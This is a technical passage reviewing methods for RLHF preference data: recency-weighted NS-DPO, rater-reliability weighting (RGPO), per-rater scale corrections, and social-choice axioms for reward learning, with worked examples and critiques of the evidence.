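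The network can still average out random mistakes, because it gives similar answers similar scores, but it can't average out mistakes that go with a recognisable feature. If 10% of raters always choose the longer answer and the other 90% ignore length, the longer of two equally good answers wins 55% of judgements, so the network learns to score it 0.20 higher. Reinforcement learning can magnify this preference. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, two answers that start out equally likely end up at 88% for the longer one and 12% for the shorter.

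### Discounting old judgements

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add recency weighting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model's implied scores to the judged pairs without a separate reward model. They call the result NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO:

loss = − sum over judged pairs of γ^(T − t − 1) × ln σ(implied score of chosen − implied score of rejected)

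Here T is the current period, t is the period of the judgement, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest pairs have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, the weight halves every 13.5 periods. The same weights work for an ordinary reward model.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They created the changes in preference themselves, spreading the data over 100 artificial periods:

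- **Opinions by country.** The preferences on survey questions started as those of people in the United States and gradually became those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points.
- **A switch of reward model.** One reward model labelled the pairs before period 51, 66 or 81, and a different one labelled the rest. The researchers varied the share of pairs on which the two disagreed from 50% to 100%.
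- **From helpful to safe.** The labels first favoured the more helpful answer and later the safer one, with either a sudden or a gradual change.

They measured how often the trained model's implied scores agreed with the newest preferences on test pairs.

| Change in preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Sudden, recent and affecting most pairs | NS-DPO up to 20 points ahead of DPO |
| Sudden, affecting at most 70% of pairs (switch of reward model) | About equal |
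| Gradual, from helpful to safe | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead |
| Gradual, from one country to another | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO around 55% |
| None | About equal |

The weights explain the largest gains. If every preference reverses at period 81, 80% of the pairs reflect the old preference, so plain DPO learns it. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 periods hold 65% of the total weight, so the new preference outweighs the old one. If the reversal had come only ten periods before the end, the old pairs would still have had more weight. Adding the period to the prompt so that the model could learn the change itself made no significant difference.

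Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO does no harm when preferences haven't changed, but their evidence is weak. With γ at 0.95, their 10,000 training pairs have an effective sample size of about 3,900. That may be enough for this task, but NS-DPO could do more harm with a smaller dataset. Their test set of 500 pairs also gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points, which could hide a modest loss. In their theory, though, the upper bound on NS-DPO's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

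Choosing γ is also harder in practice than in these tests. For the change from helpful to safe, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change. A change at period 81 gives a γ of about 0.76, which halves the weights every 2.5 periods. A developer with real data wouldn't know whether or when preferences had changed.

Simulated drift can't show how real raters change. In these datasets, the new labels are correct by definition and the mix of questions stays the same. On Chatbot Arena, voters became harder to satisfy but mostly kept preferring the same models. In that case, discounting old pairs would only waste data. The tests measure agreement with labels, and nobody compared the answers the trained models wrote.

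The public dataset PRISM includes real dates. In it, 1,500 people from many countries rated AI answers from 0 to 100. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) estimated how each person used the scale. Estimates from the earliest 80% of ratings reduced the error in predicting the rest by 7.55%, close to the 8.58% reduction when the ratings were split at random. People's rating habits therefore seem to have lasted through the collection period. Raj didn't test whether giving older ratings less weight would help.

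Some changes may be too quick for recency weighting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a rater's state can shift their judgements, while the standard fit treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. If someone becomes harsher after an hour of reading poor answers, weighting with a half-life of months won't correct for it. Datasets rarely record a rater's state or what they have already seen, and many don't identify the rater.

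### Four ways to handle differences between raters

| Approach | Effect on a rater's judgements | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes all judgements by raters below a threshold | Also removes the questions that only they judged |
| Weighting | Multiplies the rater's part of the loss by a fixed weight | Depends on where the weight comes from |
| Joint estimation | Reduces the effect of judgements that contradict the network | Can protect the network's own mistakes |
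| Separate rewards | Fits a reward to each rater or group | Leaves little data for each, and someone must still choose which reward to use |

Filtering is weighting with only two weights, 0 and 1. It does more harm in reward-model training than on a leaderboard because the network has to learn about many subjects. If the two raters who judged all the medical answers fall below the reliability threshold, the network learns nothing from human judgements about medicine.

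*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by their consistency, including whether they give the same verdict at a later date or when the question is reworded. The developer can average the separate measures or take the lowest. A rater who scores 0.9 on three measures and 0.4 on the fourth would get a weight of 0.78 with the average but 0.4 with the minimum. Someone with unusual but stable preferences keeps a high weight under either rule, which is an advantage over weights based on agreement with other raters.

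Joint estimation puts the guessing model for raters inside the training loss. If a rater really judges with probability q and otherwise guesses, the push to widen a score gap becomes

push = (probability that the judgement was genuine) × (1 − σ(gap))

Suppose q is 0.8 and the rater chooses an answer that the network scores 3 points below the other. Under the plain loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.95. Under the guessing model, the judgement has only a 27% chance of being genuine, and the magnitude falls to 0.26. The smaller gradient helps if the rater misclicked, but it slows the correction if the rater spotted an error that the network can't recognise. The method works even if raters judge different pairs, because the network's scores connect their judgements.

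Tests with simulated bad raters can't show which approach is best when real raters disagree. Researchers who reverse labels at random treat the original labels as correct, so giving the reversed labels less weight is bound to look like an improvement. Two real raters may disagree because one is careless or because they want different things.

### An experiment with 227 identified raters

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used real rater identities to train language models. Their data came from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them experts in the subject. Their method, RGPO, estimates reliability before training begins:

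1. For each rater, estimate the chance of each verdict (first answer, tie or second answer) given each possible true preference.
2. Use these chances to infer the true preference for every pair, then re-estimate the chances, and repeat until both settle.
3. Discard the pairs whose most likely true preference is a tie, and label the others with the inferred winner.
4. Give each remaining pair a weight that rises with agreement among its raters, counting reliable raters more.

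A pair's weight is 0.88 if five equally reliable raters are unanimous and 0.51 if they split 3–2. The baseline counted every rater equally, gave every pair the same weight and discarded ties. Huang and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using DPO and two variants, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred their answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

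| Model and training method | AlpacaEval, baseline | AlpacaEval, RGPO | Arena-Hard, baseline | Arena-Hard, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen, IPO | 54.6% | 55.8% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

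The average gain is 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on Arena-Hard, where two of the six results got worse. Huang and colleagues mark four of the AlpacaEval gains and two of the Arena-Hard gains as statistically significant. They don't report how much the main results vary across repeated training runs.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing who cast each vote. RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the baseline, so it trained on fewer and probably clearer pairs. Huang and colleagues tried a simpler filter, removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence. For Llama with DPO, this achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard but only a fifth on AlpacaEval. A closer comparison would remove as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes regardless of who voted.

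Their second dataset strengthens this doubt. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated judgements at the same position in each pair's list as if they came from one rater. RGPO again raised all six AlpacaEval scores. They argue that the positions differ systematically, for instance in average score, and so contain some information about raters. But the gains could also come from discarding contested pairs, which doesn't require knowing who made each judgement.

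Weighting pairs by rater agreement helped only when the weighting was mild. For Llama with DPO, removing it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 38.3% to 37.5%. A steeper version, which cut the weight of a 3–2 split to about 0.03, scored 35.5%, no better than the baseline. Pairs that raters disagreed on therefore seem to contain useful information.

Some raters had very low reliability estimates, mainly because they had judged few pairs. RGPO can therefore give a new rater as low an estimate as a careless one. Adding a prior on rater reliability would prevent this.

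### A correction for each rater

Raj's method keeps one shared reward model but adjusts its scores to each rater's use of the scale:

predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

A generous rater has a high offset, and one who uses the extremes of the scale has a steep slope. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the average of all raters, more strongly when a rater has fewer ratings. If the slope estimated from a rater's own data is 2, the average slope is 1 and the rater's data get 60% of the weight, the combined estimate is 1.6.

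Across 1,394 PRISM raters, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points with one correction shared by all raters, 23.7 with a separate correction for each rater, and 23.3 when the separate corrections were pulled towards the average. Predictions improved for 72% of raters and got worse for the rest. The method needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it does worse than the shared correction.

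Most of this gain is irrelevant to pairwise judgements. Correcting only the offset reduces the error by 7.5%, nearly as much as the full method, but the offset cancels out when one person compares two answers. A positive slope changes the size of the gap between the answers but not their order. Accuracy on pairs was therefore 68.3% with or without the individual corrections. On MultiPref, where raters choose from a few levels of preference, the method reduced the error by only 0.5%.

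Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel the pairs, then trained language models on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But if both answers in a pair get the same rater's correction, the correction can't change which one scores higher. The gain may therefore come from replacing people's labels with the reward model's. Relabelling with uncorrected rewards would test this.

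Giving each group its own reward would need less data from each person, but it works only if group membership predicts how people judge. Raj checked age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only gender had a reliable link to either number, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This is evidence against using demographic groups to correct for how raters use the scale. It doesn't show whether the groups prefer different answers, which is the main reason for giving them separate rewards.

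### Careless raters or a minority view

A 2026 statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that when raters differ, the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate. Suppose 70 raters prefer one answer and 30 prefer another. If the 70 each have a weight of 1 and the 30 each have a weight of 0.5, the first answer's share rises from 70% to 70/(70 + 15) = 82%.

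The weights correct an error if the 30 didn't read the answers properly and would otherwise have chosen the first one. But if they read both and wanted something different, the weights discount a real preference. The votes are identical in both cases, so no method can tell which case applies from this pair alone.

Training can then enlarge the difference. With β at 0.5 and both answers equally likely at the start, the model would give the second answer 16% of the time with equal weights and 4% with reduced weights. Showing the pair to the 30 raters again would help the developer decide, because careless raters change their choice more often.

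### When the fit contradicts every rater

Equal weights don't guarantee that the reward will respect the raters' preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two requirements from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward must rank it higher.
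- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a wide range of similar losses can violate both.

In a simplified version of their construction, 100 raters judge every pair of four answers that differ in length and accuracy. Seventy raters care mostly about accuracy and would accept 20 extra words for one more point of it. The other 30 always prefer the shorter answer.

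| Answer | Words | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 90 | 1.00 |
| B | 200 | 90 | 0.71 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 0.00 |
| D | 90 | 41 | −0.02 |

All 100 raters prefer D to C because D is both shorter and more accurate, but the fit ranks D last. The fit also violates majority consistency, because the majority's order is A, B, D, C, and a reward with more weight on accuracy would produce that order.

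This happens because the model has to fit every judgement with only two numbers, one for length and one for accuracy. Because 70% prefer A to B, the fit must reward length. A large reward for accuracy would then predict that almost everyone prefers A and B to C and D, but 30% don't. The best fit therefore rewards one point of accuracy only as much as about 3 extra words, so D loses more for being 10 words shorter than it gains for being one point more accurate.

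A real reward model has thousands of features and usually adjusts them during training, so it has more ways to avoid this error. If every answer could have its own score, as on a leaderboard, and raters judged all pairs equally often, the fit would satisfy Pareto optimality, but it could still rank an answer below one that most raters consider worse. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 3 to 2, but the fit puts B 53 points ahead of A on the Elo scale. This happens because the Bradley-Terry order follows total wins when every answer has the same number of judgements, and B wins 7 of its 10 while A wins 6.

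Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It favours answers that beat the most others by majority vote, but never contradicts a unanimous preference.

### When majority preferences prevail

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that these failures needn't occur with the data developers usually collect. They prove that if each answer can have its own score and exactly one rater judges each pair, the ordinary fit respects majority preferences, so an answer that beats all the others ranks first.

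However, the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. In the example with five raters, suppose a rater is chosen at random for each pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, while B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three judgements form a cycle and the scores are equal. B therefore comes first more often than A, although most of the five raters prefer A. The theorem guarantees that the reward follows the recorded judgements, but those can differ from what most people prefer.

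When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority vote. If every rater has a complete ranking, this method satisfies both requirements, and A comes first in the example. Training then needs a penalty or an early stop to keep the scores finite.

Taking a majority vote first also removes the minority from the data. If 70 raters prefer one answer and 30 prefer another, the first answer's share becomes 100%, a larger change than halving the minority's weight. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a language model could produce answers in proportion to their support, here 70% and 30%. The ordinary fit does this if the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences exactly, the two answers start with equal odds and β is 1. But they show that it fails a stricter requirement meant to ensure fairness to subgroups of raters.
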